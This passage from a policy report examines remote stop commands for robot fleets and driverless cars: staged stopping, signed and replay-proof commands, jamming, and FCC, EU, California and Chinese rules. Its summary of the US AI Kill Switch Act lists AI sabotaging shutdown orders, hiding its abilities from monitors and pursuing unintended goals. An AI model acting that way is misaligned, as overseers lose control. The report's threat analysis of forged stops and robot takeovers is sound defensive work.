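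Suppose the operator of the 500 faulty cars parks them in ten batches of 50, two minutes apart. The last batch leaves the road 18 minutes after the first, and the average car drives for nine minutes longer than if all were stopped at once, which adds 75 vehicle-hours of driving with the fault. If parking at the roadside cuts the risk of a collision at each stop from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, it prevents an average of 0.45 collisions. The delay is worthwhile unless the fault causes more than about one collision per 170 vehicle-hours, which is coincidentally the same threshold as before.

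Sending the order in batches also lets the operator catch mistakes early. If the first 50 cars stop in junctions instead of parking places, the operator can correct the order before sending it to the other 450.

The order of the batches also matters. Starting with empty cars near available parking makes sense, as does leading cars off fast roads before they stop. Smith saw pictures from San Francisco of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and he points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing certain cars first. That is difficult for a control centre that handles each request separately.

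Staging works only while the operator can reach its cars. If a central server fails and every heartbeat timer runs out within the same second, the cars will all stop together. Each car therefore needs to be able to reach the roadside on its own. According to 凤凰网科技, a draft Chinese standard would require something close to this by making cars handle lost connections locally.

### Restarting, and who decides

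Restarting 500 cars at once would recreate many of the problems of stopping them at once, and it would test the repair on the whole fleet. A safer plan is to release a few first, watch them, and then release more.

How long the operator should watch the repaired cars depends on how often the fault caused harm. If it caused one collision per 170 vehicle-hours, about 500 vehicle-hours without one would give the operator 95% confidence that the rate has fallen. Ten cars could reach that total in 50 hours each. But if the repair hasn't worked, the cars would have three collisions on average in that time, so the first cars should carry safety drivers, as some of Baidu's did when they reappeared in Wuhan.

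For a fault that causes one collision per 5,000 vehicle-hours, the same confidence takes 15,000 vehicle-hours, or two months of continuous driving by ten cars. In that case the operator needs other evidence, such as reproducing the fault in simulation and showing that the repair removes it. If nobody has found the cause, a week without a collision among a few cars proves very little.

The person who releases the robots should be able to check whether the original danger has gone. For one robot with a muddy camera, a trained technician can do this after cleaning the lens and checking for people around the machine. After a fire, the fire department knows when the street is clear, and the operator can then decide whether its robots are fit to return. Waymo sensibly reopened San Francisco the next day except in areas that still had no power.

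After a bad update, the manufacturer's engineers have to show that the repair works, but they shouldn't approve it alone. The manufacturer and the operator both lose money for every hour the fleet is stopped, so a safety manager who is not responsible for revenue could give the final approval. After a serious injury, the regulator probably should give it instead.

Regulators also have to decide who can lift their own orders. California's Public Utilities Commission asked companies whether its staff should be able to reinstate suspended permits for pilot programmes and for paid service with a safety driver. For driverless service, it asked whether a company should have to file a formal request showing how it had resolved the problem. Waymo answered that staff should generally be able to reinstate driverless permits too, without a formal filing, unless the circumstances were unusual. Letting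 staff decide would save time, and the review need not be weaker if the company still has to show what went wrong and how it fixed it. Baidu had not given the public that explanation when its cars returned to Wuhan.

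## Protecting the stop command from misuse

A command that can halt 500 faulty cars also works on healthy ones, so an operator that builds a fleet-wide stop gives criminals, hostile governments and disgruntled employees something to attack. Vermeer and colleagues say an attacker could cause traffic jams of disabled driverless cars, and the Wuhan outage caused one without any attacker.

Misuse can take four forms. In a forged stop, someone without authority sends a command that the robot accepts as genuine. In a blocked stop, someone keeps a genuine command from arriving, so a dangerous robot keeps operating. In a takeover, an intruder uses the stop channel to steer the robot or change its software. Finally, someone with a valid key can abuse it. A supervisor might halt the fleet on their last day at work, or a manufacturer might halt a customer's robots during a dispute over money.

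### Signed commands and old recordings

The error checks in IEC 62745 are little use against a forger, who can give a false message a correct check value.

A digital signature solves this problem. The control centre keeps a secret number, the private key, and uses it to calculate a signature for each command. The robot has a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. If anyone alters the command, the check fails. A thief who takes a robot apart finds only the public key and can't use it to forge a stop command for another robot. One common type of signature is 64 bytes long, so signing ten heartbeats a second adds about 5 kilobits a second, a small load even for a poor mobile connection.

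A signature doesn't show when the control centre sent the message. Someone could record a genuine stop command and send it again days later. Replaying an old heartbeat is more dangerous, because it could keep a robot running after the supervisor had withheld the signal. The usual remedy is to number the messages and have the robot reject any message whose number isn't higher than the last one it accepted. The robot has to store that number where it will survive a power cut, or all the old messages become valid again when it restarts.

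Numbering doesn't catch a new heartbeat that someone has delayed. To catch the delay, the robot can regularly send the control centre a random number, which the next signed heartbeat must contain. The robot starts its timer when it sends the number, so any delay on the way counts toward the timeout.

### A channel that can only stop

The best protection against a takeover is a stop channel that carries almost no commands. If the receiver accepts only "stop" and "disable", an intruder who steals the key still can't use the channel to drive a robot into a crowd. Vermeer and colleagues recommend a similar principle from cybersecurity, least functionality, which limits a robot to the features its task requires so that a hijacked one can do less harm.

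Some robots need to reach a safe place before they stop. They can choose the place themselves from a map they already have, so the stop command doesn't need to include a destination. If it did, a forger could send 1,000 robots to the same junction.

Releasing a stopped robot should require a different key from stopping it. Otherwise, someone who stole the stop key could also put a dangerous robot back on the pavement. If the receiver is wired so that it can only allow or cut power to the motors, as on the Athena rescue robot, an intruder can't use a flaw in the receiver's software to reach the driving computer.

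A narrow stop channel doesn't protect the ordinary connection that carries video, routes and software updates. An intruder who breaks into that connection doesn't need the stop channel to interfere with the robot, so the operator must secure both.

### One key for each robot

If the whole fleet shares one private key, a thief who steals it can command every robot. With a separate key for each robot, a technician who loses the handset for robot 412 puts only that robot at risk.

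Giving each robot its own key only helps if the server checks which robot the key belongs to. Early in 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his own DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. According to Fortune (2026), DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* lists live camera feeds, microphone audio and maps among the data he could reach. He reported the problem through The Verge, and DJI said it had fixed the flaw. Better encryption would not have kept him from reaching the other vacuums, because his credentials were genuine.

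The control centre still needs access to every robot's key, which makes it the obvious place to attack. It can store the keys in a device that signs commands but never reveals the keys. An intruder could still use the device to sign stop commands for 1,000 robots, so the device should also limit how many commands it signs per minute. At ten a minute, stopping 1,000 robots would take 100 minutes, by which time somebody in the control room should have noticed.

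### Two people for a fleet-wide stop

The limit would also slow a genuine fleet-wide stop, so the operator needs a way to lift it. A reasonable rule would let one supervisor stop one robot immediately but require two people with different keys to stop the fleet. The signing device has to enforce this rule, because an employee who intends to break it could ignore a staff handbook.

Waiting for a second person to approve a stop keeps faulty cars on the road for longer. In the earlier example of 500 cars with a fault that causes one collision per 170 vehicle-hours, a one-minute wait adds about eight vehicle-hours of driving, or 0.05 expected collisions. Wrongly stopping all 500 cars in their lanes would cause an expected 0.5 collisions. Two-person approval is therefore worthwhile if it prevents at least one wrongful stop for every ten genuine stops it delays. The case for it is much weaker if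 the cars stop at the roadside, where the assumed risk is ten times lower, because it would then have to prevent one wrongful stop for every genuine one.

The second person also has to be reachable. If only two people hold keys and each is available 90% of the time, both are available 81% of the time. If any two of five key-holders can approve the stop, enough of them are available 99.95% of the time, assuming that their absences are independent.

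Logs help to identify who misused the stop command, though they cannot prevent misuse. Each entry should record who sent the command, to which robots, when and why, and whether the robots obeyed. It should also contain a short fingerprint calculated from the text of the previous entry, so that changing an old entry creates a mismatch with the next. The people who can stop robots should not be able to edit the log, and someone else should keep a copy. Each robot should also keep its own log. If a robot has logged a stop that the control centre never sent, someone else has probably gained unauthorised access.

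### What a jammer can do

None of these defences stops a jammer, because blocking radio signals requires no key. A heartbeat prevents a jammer from keeping a dangerous robot running, but it also lets the jammer stop every robot within range.

A heartbeat signal is worth having on a delivery robot that moves at walking pace, because a needless stop is usually less dangerous than a robot that can't be stopped remotely. A car or a drone needs the signal too, but should respond to losing it by pulling over or landing. If the robot has a second connection on a different type of network, an attacker would have to jam both to cut off the heartbeat.

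A jammer also affects only nearby robots. Suppose 1,000 robots are spread evenly over 100 square kilometres and a jammer blocks all signals within 500 m. It would stop about eight robots, and the operator could roughly locate the jammer because eight neighbouring robots would lose contact at once. Someone who shut down the server that sends the heartbeats would stop all 1,000. An operator worried about mass stops should therefore spend more on protecting that server, and on a backup in another building, than on resisting jammers.

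### The American restrictions on foreign-made robots

On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator of radio equipment, restricted new foreign-made robots by adding "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. The law required the FCC to act on a determination it had received the day before from a group of government agencies convened by the White House (FCC, 2026). The agencies warned that hostile actors could use data from robots to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots".

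New models of equipment on the list cannot receive the FCC approval that most electronic devices need before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), people can keep using robots they own, and shops can still import and sell models the FCC has already approved. Federal agencies can also still buy and use foreign-made robots.

The law firm K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) gives the definition of an advanced robotic device. The robot must move over the ground, operate at a distance from a person and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any dock. It must also have a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a connection of at least 200 kilobits a second, and software that controls its navigation, perception, data collection or remote commands. A heartbeat signal needs far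 less than 200 kilobits a second, so the definition would not cover a robot whose only connection was a slow stop channel. It probably covers any robot that sends usable video to a supervisor.

| Machine | Position of new foreign-made models |
|---|---|
| Delivery robot, warehouse mobile robot, humanoid or robot dog | Barred unless exempted |
| Robot vacuum or lawnmower that meets the definition | Barred unless exempted |
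| Driverless car | Outside this entry; a Commerce Department rule covers links to China and Russia |
| Drone | Outside this entry; a separate one has covered drones since December 2025 |
| Fixed industrial arm or regulated medical robot | Outside this entry |

The title of The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* is misleading, because the FCC's Covered List entry covers robots from every foreign country. A robot is exempt if it is built in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of its total component cost. That share rises to 75% in 2029, according to the law firm Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). K&L Gates, another law firm, gives 70%, but Sidley cites the procurement regulation itself.

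### The security findings behind the restrictions

The agencies cited three findings. One was a flaw, discovered early in 2026, that opened thousands of home robots to remote access, including their cameras, microphones and maps. The description matches the DJI case. Another was a September 2025 exploit that let an attacker take over a humanoid and scan for others nearby. The agencies feared this could lead to a "humanoid botnet", a group of hijacked robots that spreads by itself. K&L Gates notes that public reports linked the exploit to robots from Unitree, the Chinese maker of the G1. The third was an April 2025 report of what appeared to be a pre-installed backdoor, or hidden way in, that gave full control of robot dogs and access to their cameras.

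These findings differ in strength. The DJI flaw exposed real homes, but the owner who found it reported it rather than exploiting it. The humanoid exploit made a takeover possible, while the self-spreading botnet was a prediction. The report on the robot dogs describes what the backdoor allowed, but that doesn't show why it was there or whether anyone had used it. All three findings concern spying or takeover, not forged or blocked stop commands. They are good evidence that robot makers have protected remote connections poorly, and a compulsory stop channel would add another to protect.

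The restrictions don't address that weakness directly, because they depend on where a robot was made. An American robot with one key for the whole fleet could still go on sale, while a well-protected Swedish one would need an exemption from the Department of War. The Decoder, citing The Verge, reports that exemption applicants must state where a robot was designed and built and commit to American production, but aren't asked about security. FindLaw makes the same point about the application. The review may go beyond the form, however. Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* quotes an FCC notice that makes approvals depend on "updated vetting of the products" as well as on the maker's plan to move production to the United States.

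The first exemptions went to Husqvarna's robotic lawnmowers and to warehouse robots from the Indian company ANSCER. By 25 November, 71 companies had exemptions for robots, drones, routers and power inverters, and reviews took an average of 24 days, according to Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots* calls the measure primarily a national security action, but also industrial policy that gives American makers a protected market.

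Sidley explains that older foreign robots could not have received even a minor security patch without special permission. On the same day, the FCC issued a waiver that allows consumer-protecting software updates until at least 1 January 2029. The waiver excludes hardware changes, so an operator might need its own permission to fit a separate stop circuit. The FCC granted its first hardware waiver for an already approved robot in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026).

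### When the manufacturer holds the switch

The FCC also listed foreign-made power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. One reason the agencies gave was that remote connections "could enable foreign firms to turn off the inverters". A safety regulator may want someone to have the same power over a robot, so it matters a great deal who can send the stop command.

Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong in 2025. Ruter reported that Yutong could reach the bus's battery and power controls over the mobile network, and could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The test did not show that Yutong had ever stopped a customer's bus or planned to. Yutong had this access through a connection for software updates and diagnostics, which many robots also have. A manufacturer that can replace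 a robot's software can usually stop the robot too, even if nobody has built a kill switch.

CNN, citing an unnamed local businessman, reported in May 2022 that Russian troops had taken farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. Some of it was taken to Chechnya, where the thieves found that someone had locked it remotely. If the account is right, it shows that a machine can be disabled from across a border and against the wishes of whoever has it. It is weaker evidence about remote stops, because locking a parked combine harvester is much easier than safely halting a moving robot.

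Most people would probably side with the dealer in that case. But a manufacturer able to lock stolen harvesters could also lock those of a farmer who has missed a payment, because the machine can't distinguish a theft from an ownership dispute.

### Unpaid bills, repairs and cameras

A company that leases robots has a reason to switch them off when a customer stops paying, but this is a poor use of a safety command. If a care home's robot is stopped over a late invoice while lifting a patient, the patient is put in danger over someone else's debt. The company can instead end the lease and collect the robot or, after giving notice, keep it from starting its next shift. The stop key should stay with people who don't handle debts, and the log should record a reason for every shutdown so that the customer can challenge it.

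Manufacturers can also disable machines to control who repairs them. In December 2023, the Polish security group Dragon Sector said it had found code in trains built by Newag that immobilised them after they had stood in competitors' workshops. Newag denied responsibility. The alleged locks were in the trains' own software, so no one had to send a command. A robot's owner could also be forced to rely on the manufacturer for repairs if only the manufacturer can release the robot after a stop. An independent technician who has replaced a worn brake and tested it should be able to get the robot released without the owner buying a second repair from the manufacturer.

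Remote supervision also collects a lot of information about people who never agreed to it. If 1,000 delivery robots each stream video for ten hours a day, the fleet sends 10,000 hours of it daily, much of it showing pedestrians and front doors. The fleet's monitor in the earlier example raised about 61 alarms a day. If each robot kept its video on board and sent two minutes of it only after an alarm, supervisors would receive about two hours a day, though they would see less of what the monitor misses. They could still open a robot's camera if a bystander called, provided that the log recorded who looked and why.

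In a home, the robot's map and microphone can reveal even more, and the owner may reasonably want to disconnect it from the network. A small vacuum could keep working offline, since its owner can pick it up. A heavy humanoid that relies on remote supervision should enter a safe state when disconnected, and the seller should explain this before the sale.

### After the manufacturer closes

In December 2024, the American company Embodied told owners of Moxie, its companion robot for children, that it was closing and that the robots would not work without its servers. If a manufacturer closed, a robot that needs its heartbeat signal would also stop, while one that relies only on stop commands would keep working with nobody left to stop it.

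Operators can avoid both outcomes by running the stop server themselves, or by having the right to move it to another company. The robot would then need a way to accept a new owner's keys. This should require physical access to the robot and proof of ownership, so that a thief couldn't do it. The manufacturer could also leave its software and update keys with an independent custodian, who would release them if the manufacturer closed. Somebody would still have to maintain the software. An operator with 1,000 robots could pay engineers to do that, but a family with one humanoid would have to rely on another company or stop using the robot.

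## What laws and standards already require

Few laws require autonomous robots to have a remote stop. The broadest is the European Union's new machinery law, which applies from 20 January 2027 and will require one on many mobile robots. California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles in 2026, but they require companies to move vehicles out of an area rather than halt them. Several other measures that news reports link with kill switches are only proposals.

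### The European machinery law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets the safety requirements that machines must meet before sale or first use in the EU. Section 3.2.4 of Annex III concerns "autonomous mobile machinery", meaning mobile machinery that can ensure all its essential safety functions in its working area without an operator's constant involvement. Warehouse carts and delivery robots seem to fit this definition.

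Such a machine must have, "where relevant", a supervisory function that sends information to a supervisor and lets the supervisor remotely stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The function may not allow anything else, so a supervisor can't use it to drive a robot along the rest of its route. It resembles the narrow stop channel described earlier, except that it can also start the machine, which makes a stolen key more dangerous.

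The machine must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation and movement, and must alert the supervisor when a dangerous situation needs intervention. A robot can't do either if its sensors miss the danger.

A stranger condition is that the manufacturer must design the function to allow these orders only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or on a screen, and the protective devices are working. That makes sense for starting a robot, but it would also prevent the supervisor from stopping one when the video froze or a safety sensor failed, which is when the supervisor most needs to. The drafters probably had starting and moving in mind, but the text makes no exception for stopping.

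The same section requires that the machine be unable to operate when its supervisory function is not active. A manufacturer can avoid the problem by treating frozen video or a failed sensor as a loss of that function, so that the robot stops without anyone pressing the button.

This provision comes close to requiring a heartbeat, since a robot can hardly check that its link to the supervisor is active without regular signals. However, section 3.2.4 sets no time limit. The European Union is more explicit about remote-controlled machinery, which must stop automatically and immediately in any of four situations:

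- the driver loses control;
- the machine receives a stop signal;
- the machine detects a fault in a safety-related part;
- no validation signal arrives "within a specified time".

The last is a heartbeat, though the Regulation doesn't specify a number of seconds for it. A person who guides a machine by remote control counts as its driver. In Chicago, a remote operator steered a delivery robot through a bus shelter. If that happened in Europe, the operator would count as the driver, so the explicit heartbeat rule would apply while they were steering. The vaguer section 3.2.4 would apply for the rest of the trip.

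The section also does not set a staffing level. It requires the supervisory function to be active whenever the robot works, but the Regulation defines supervision as "non permanent", so a person does not have to watch all the time. An operator could perhaps comply with a working screen and one employee on call.

Section 3.2.4 gives no power to the police or a regulator and doesn't provide for disabling a robot. A supervisor who has stopped a robot after an injury could restart it a minute later if the working area was visible and the protective devices were working.

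### Which robots the machinery law leaves out

The Regulation excludes motor vehicles covered by EU vehicle-approval law, so it does not apply to driverless cars. It also excludes aircraft, as well as other aeronautical products where aviation law already covers the same safety requirements, so most drones fall outside it too. It does not apply to machines built specially for the police or the military, or to research machines for temporary use in laboratories.

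A delivery robot that moves at walking pace should be covered, because EU vehicle approval generally applies only to vehicles designed to exceed 25 km/h. An arm mounted on a driverless van is covered, even though the van is not. A robot vacuum probably isn't covered, since the Regulation excludes most household appliances for domestic use that come under the EU's low-voltage or radio-equipment rules. A humanoid for the home is harder to classify, because its seller might call it an appliance, although a 65 kg machine that can fall on a child is very different from a typical household appliance.

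The Regulation counts a company that builds robots and puts them into service itself as their manufacturer, even if it sells none.

An EU amendment of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed parts of the Machinery Regulation but not its starting date. That date is still 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly paper on the amendment and *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* by EUROGIP, a French occupational safety body. The Assembly paper also notes that the amendment's machinery provisions apply in Northern Ireland, although the rest of the United Kingdom has left EU product law.

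Machines placed on the market under the old law before that date may still be sold afterwards, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. Robots already at work don't need a supervisory function unless somebody substantially modifies them. A software change can count as a substantial modification if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and so requires new protective measures. But the definition covers only changes the manufacturer did not plan. A fleet that started work in Tallinn in 2026 could therefore run for years on the manufacturer's planned updates without coming under section 3.2.4.

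Each member state sets its own penalties, so a manufacturer that sells the same defective robot in Germany and Portugal may face two different fines. According to IBF Solutions' timetable, the states had until 20 October 2026 to notify the European Commission of their penalty rules.

### The AI Act's stop button

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure. This must bring the system to a halt in a safe state. The article sets no time limit and doesn't require the button to work from a distance.

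Until July 2026, Article 14 of the AI Act was due to apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery, alongside the machinery law. Under the amended text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, only a few of the Act's articles apply to such machines, and Article 14 is not one of them. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the machinery law that reflect Article 14 and the neighbouring articles, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. In the recitals, the European Union explains that the two laws might have overlapped and that it wanted simpler rules for machines that use AI.

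A plain-language guide, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, says the protection has been moved rather than dropped. That will be true once the Commission has written the new requirements. From January 2027 until then, a period that could last up to 18 months, a new delivery robot will have to comply with section 3.2.4 but not with any version of Article 14.

Even in 2028, the requirement will apply only to robots with high-risk AI. AI counts as high-risk here only if it is either a safety component of the machine or the machine itself, and the law requires an outside body to check the product. The amendment clarifies that software is a safety component if its failure would endanger people's health, but not if it serves only convenience or performance. A learned program that detects pedestrians would therefore be a safety component, while one that only chooses the cheapest delivery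 route would not.

Some companion robots could come under Article 14 sooner. The AI Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk whatever product they are in, and its rules for those uses apply from 2 December 2027. Emotion recognition is one of these uses, so a humanoid that recognises its owner's mood may be covered. But the stop requirement would apply to the AI system that recognises emotions, so if different software controls the legs, the humanoid could keep walking after that system is stopped.

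The international standards on emergency and wireless stops described earlier are voluntary, but they gain legal weight in the EU when the Commission lists them as "harmonised" with a law. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it meets the law's matching requirements. ISO 25785-1, the unfinished standard for balancing robots, could also gain that status. Until the Commission lists or adopts AI standards for machinery, manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act. This option depends on those standards being available, and the EU gave the late arrival of standards as one of its reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

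### California's duty to leave

California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026 that require companies to respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times during the San Francisco power cut, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Under the 30-second limit, the waits for all 31 calls would have totalled at most 15.5 minutes.

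However, the announcement gives no deadline for stopping the car or doing anything else the caller asks once the phone is answered. First responders must also have access to a manual override, which they can use once they reach the vehicle.

A separate deadline applies to fleets. Local emergency officials can send a company an electronic message that puts a geofence around a fire or another emergency. Within two minutes of receiving it, the company must direct any of its vehicles inside the zone to leave. No others may enter until the incident is over.

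The company meets the two-minute limit by sending its order, even if no car has left the zone. A car driving at 40 km/h covers 1.3 km in two minutes. The announcement sets no deadline for emptying the zone, perhaps because a car stuck behind a fire engine might be unable to leave in time.

Leaving an area is the mildest of the four commands that people call a kill switch, and it is often the right one. The police in Arizona wanted the delivery robot to leave, but it stayed put throughout their operation. Leaving would be a terrible order for a car with somebody trapped underneath, and a poor one for a car whose steering has failed or whose way out crosses a fire hose. A fire chief in California can clear a whole district of robotaxis with one message, but has no equivalent message for stopping a single car. An official would have to phone the company and ask it to stop the car, and the announcement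 mentions no power to make the company comply.

If a company ignores a geofence, the California DMV restricts or suspends its permit, depending on the circumstances. The DMV can also limit the size of a fleet and the places, speeds and weather in which it operates. Police can issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Suspending a permit is like disabling the whole fleet by legal order, since the vehicles can't return to the road until the DMV agrees, but it works far too slowly to protect the next pedestrian at risk.

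Some of these provisions took effect immediately and others start later. They cover cars, trucks and transit vehicles on the road, so they are unlikely to help if a delivery robot is pushing someone along a pavement.

### San Mateo County's resolution on humanoids

In August 2026, the Board of Supervisors of San Mateo County, just south of San Francisco, adopted a resolution on humanoid robots in commercial use that directs county staff to draft an ordinance, according to KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots*. Robot companies would have new duties only after the board passed the ordinance.

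Accounts differ on whether those duties would include a kill switch. Humanoid.guide's *San Mateo County approves commercial humanoid robot rules*, which relays an ABC7 News report, lists emergency kill switches among the requirements, along with permits, fire safety and tracking of job losses. KQED describes the permits, the fire risk from batteries and the data on jobs, but does not mention a shut-off. It also reports that Supervisor Ray Mueller, who wrote the resolution, said the legislation was not intended to put guardrails on the technology. That fits poorly with a compulsory kill switch, unless he regards the switch as an emergency response measure.

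Humanoid.guide's headline and summary also suggest that the county already has rules in force, but KQED's account of the procedure contradicts this. Neither outlet mentions a requirement for an on-site supervisor or reports that an ordinance has followed.

If the county requires a switch, its staff will have to decide which of the four commands the switch sends and who can use it. According to KQED, Tau Robotics already rents out humanoids to clean homes and offices in San Francisco, supervised by remote human operators. Those operators couldn't press a button on the robot's back, and a remote stop would help the customer in the room only if the operator was watching or answered a call.

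San Mateo County's ordinance might not apply in the county's cities, because a California county's ordinances generally apply only outside cities. A hotel in one of those cities could probably use a humanoid without the county's permit.

### The American AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House in July 2026. The bill binds nobody unless it becomes law. It concerns large AI systems in general and doesn't mention robots.

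The Secretary of Homeland Security would require each covered company to maintain the technical means to stop its AI system from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the rules, the Secretary would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, or switching customers to an earlier version. These resemble the staged stop described earlier for a fleet of cars.

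An emergency order could follow once the Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
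- concealment, by the system, of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A robot that knocked down three pedestrians would fall far short of the ten-death threshold. If it hit them because it mistook them for shadows, it would hardly have been pursuing an unintended goal either. But interference with a shutdown instruction can count even if no one is harmed, so a jammer that blocked a lawful stop command might be enough if the robot's AI was covered.

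The order must be proportionate to the incident. As soon as practicable, the company must preserve the AI model and its records, warn affected users as far as it can, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. Officials then check compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's data.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an emergency order, and would have to obey it in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Disobeying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, so a company that disobeyed for the full seven days allowed for reconsideration would risk $140 million. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day, although a minor violation or technical defect would not count if the company corrected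 it within 30 days of discovering it.

### Would the bill cover a robot fleet?

A company must meet three tests to be covered. It must operate, or build into a larger system, an AI that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It must offer that AI to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. Together with its affiliates, it must have earned at least $500 million from the AI in the previous calendar year.

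The 1,000 delivery robots in the earlier examples might pass the first test if they ran on a very large model bought from another company. They probably fail the second, because a customer who orders lunch doesn't get access to an AI model. They almost certainly fail the third, because each robot would have to bring in $500,000 a year, which at $5 a delivery means about 270 deliveries a day.

Companies that rent out humanoids come a little closer to being covered. At Tau's price of $30 an hour, a humanoid that worked ten hours every day would earn about $110,000 a year, so a company would need around 4,600 of them to earn $500 million a year. If customers instructed the robots over the internet, the company would also find it harder to argue that it wasn't offering a hosted AI service.

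A robotaxi fleet could meet the revenue test most easily. A fleet of 3,000 cars, the size of Waymo's in February 2026, would meet it if each car earned about $460 a day. The company could still argue that it sells rides, not AI. Homeland Security might cover such companies by changing the definitions of covered companies and technology, which the bill requires it to revise within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

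The bill could affect a robot fleet even if its operator wasn't covered. Suppose the robots send their camera images to a large model run by an AI company that meets all three tests. If Homeland Security ordered the company to stop the model, every robot that depended on it would lose its controller at the same moment. The U.S. House text requires the company to notify operators "to the extent practicable" and directs the Secretary to consider backups and the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. But it doesn't require the robots to reach a safe state before the model stops. A delivery robot could brake and wait on the pavement, but a humanoid that needed the model to balance would fall.

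### China's switch for emotional behaviour

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology sought comments on a plan for a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids. The standard would let users turn off a robot's emotional mode with one touch, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026) adds that the switch could be physical or digital.

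This switch turns off the robot's companionship. A humanoid carrying a pot of soup would stop flattering its owner but keep carrying the soup. Neither account mentions any requirement to stop the robot's movement.

Another standard in the same package might include a stop requirement. N1's *Kina uvodi etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026) reports that the ethics standard is one of nine mandatory standards the ministry plans, and that others cover mechanical safety and the control of complete machines. A stop requirement would fit naturally in those, but N1 doesn't describe their contents. N1 also reports that the ministry was asking whether to begin drafting, so Eastern Eye's description of the proposals as "draft standards" is premature. Each project has 18 months, which would take the work to about the middle of 2028.

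The humanoid makers Unitree and UBTECH are among the main drafters of the ethics standard. They know better than most what happens when a humanoid stops at the wrong moment, but they would benefit from requirements that their current robots already meet.

One proposal in the ethics standard would require every humanoid to have a unique identifier that nobody can alter. If bystanders could read it from the outside, they could tell the operator which robot to stop remotely.

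The Chinese humanoid standard and the draft standard for driverless cars mentioned earlier both deal with lost connections. As described in news reports, neither gives a supervisor, a user or the police a command to stop a robot that is still connected.

### The rules compared

| Rule and status | Who must be able to stop what | On whose order | How fast | Into what state | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
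| EU machinery law, from 20 January 2027 | A supervisor, autonomous mobile machinery, "where relevant" | The supervisor's own decision | No figure | Stopped, or moved to a safe position and safe state | Set by each member state |
| AI Act, Article 14, for machinery through new requirements by 2 August 2028 | People overseeing high-risk AI, that AI | Their own decision | No figure | Halted in a safe state | Set by each member state under the machinery law |
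| California's driverless-vehicle rules, adopted April 2026, partly in force | No duty to halt; companies must clear their vehicles from a zone | Local emergency officials | Calls answered in 30 seconds; fleet directed to leave within 2 minutes | Outside the zone | Permit restrictions or suspension |
| San Mateo County's resolution, August 2026, no ordinance reported | Undecided; one account mentions kill switches on commercial humanoids | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | None yet |
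| US AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced July 2026 | Large AI companies, their own AI systems | Secretary of Homeland Security, after a covered incident | Confirmation "as soon as practicable" | AI restricted, suspended or shut down; no safe state specified for robots that use it | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order |
| China's planned ethics standard, proposed December 2026 | A user, a humanoid's emotional mode | The user's own decision | One touch | Emotional mode off; the robot may keep moving | None reported |

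## Whether and when to make it compulsory

The European Union will require a remote stop on many new mobile robots from January 2027. Most other governments leave the decision to the companies that build and run the robots. A mandate could cover the stop equipment, the people who use that equipment, or both, and the costs differ greatly. The parts for the Athena rescue robot's remote stop cost about €83. A supervisor who earns $20 an hour and covers 40 delivery robots for ten hours a day costs $5 a day for each robot, or about $1,800 a year per robot.

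### Why operators may provide too little

A pedestrian can't inspect a delivery robot before sharing the pavement with it, and can't refuse to share. The operator decides how closely to supervise the robot and keeps any savings, but pays for only part of the harm the robot causes.

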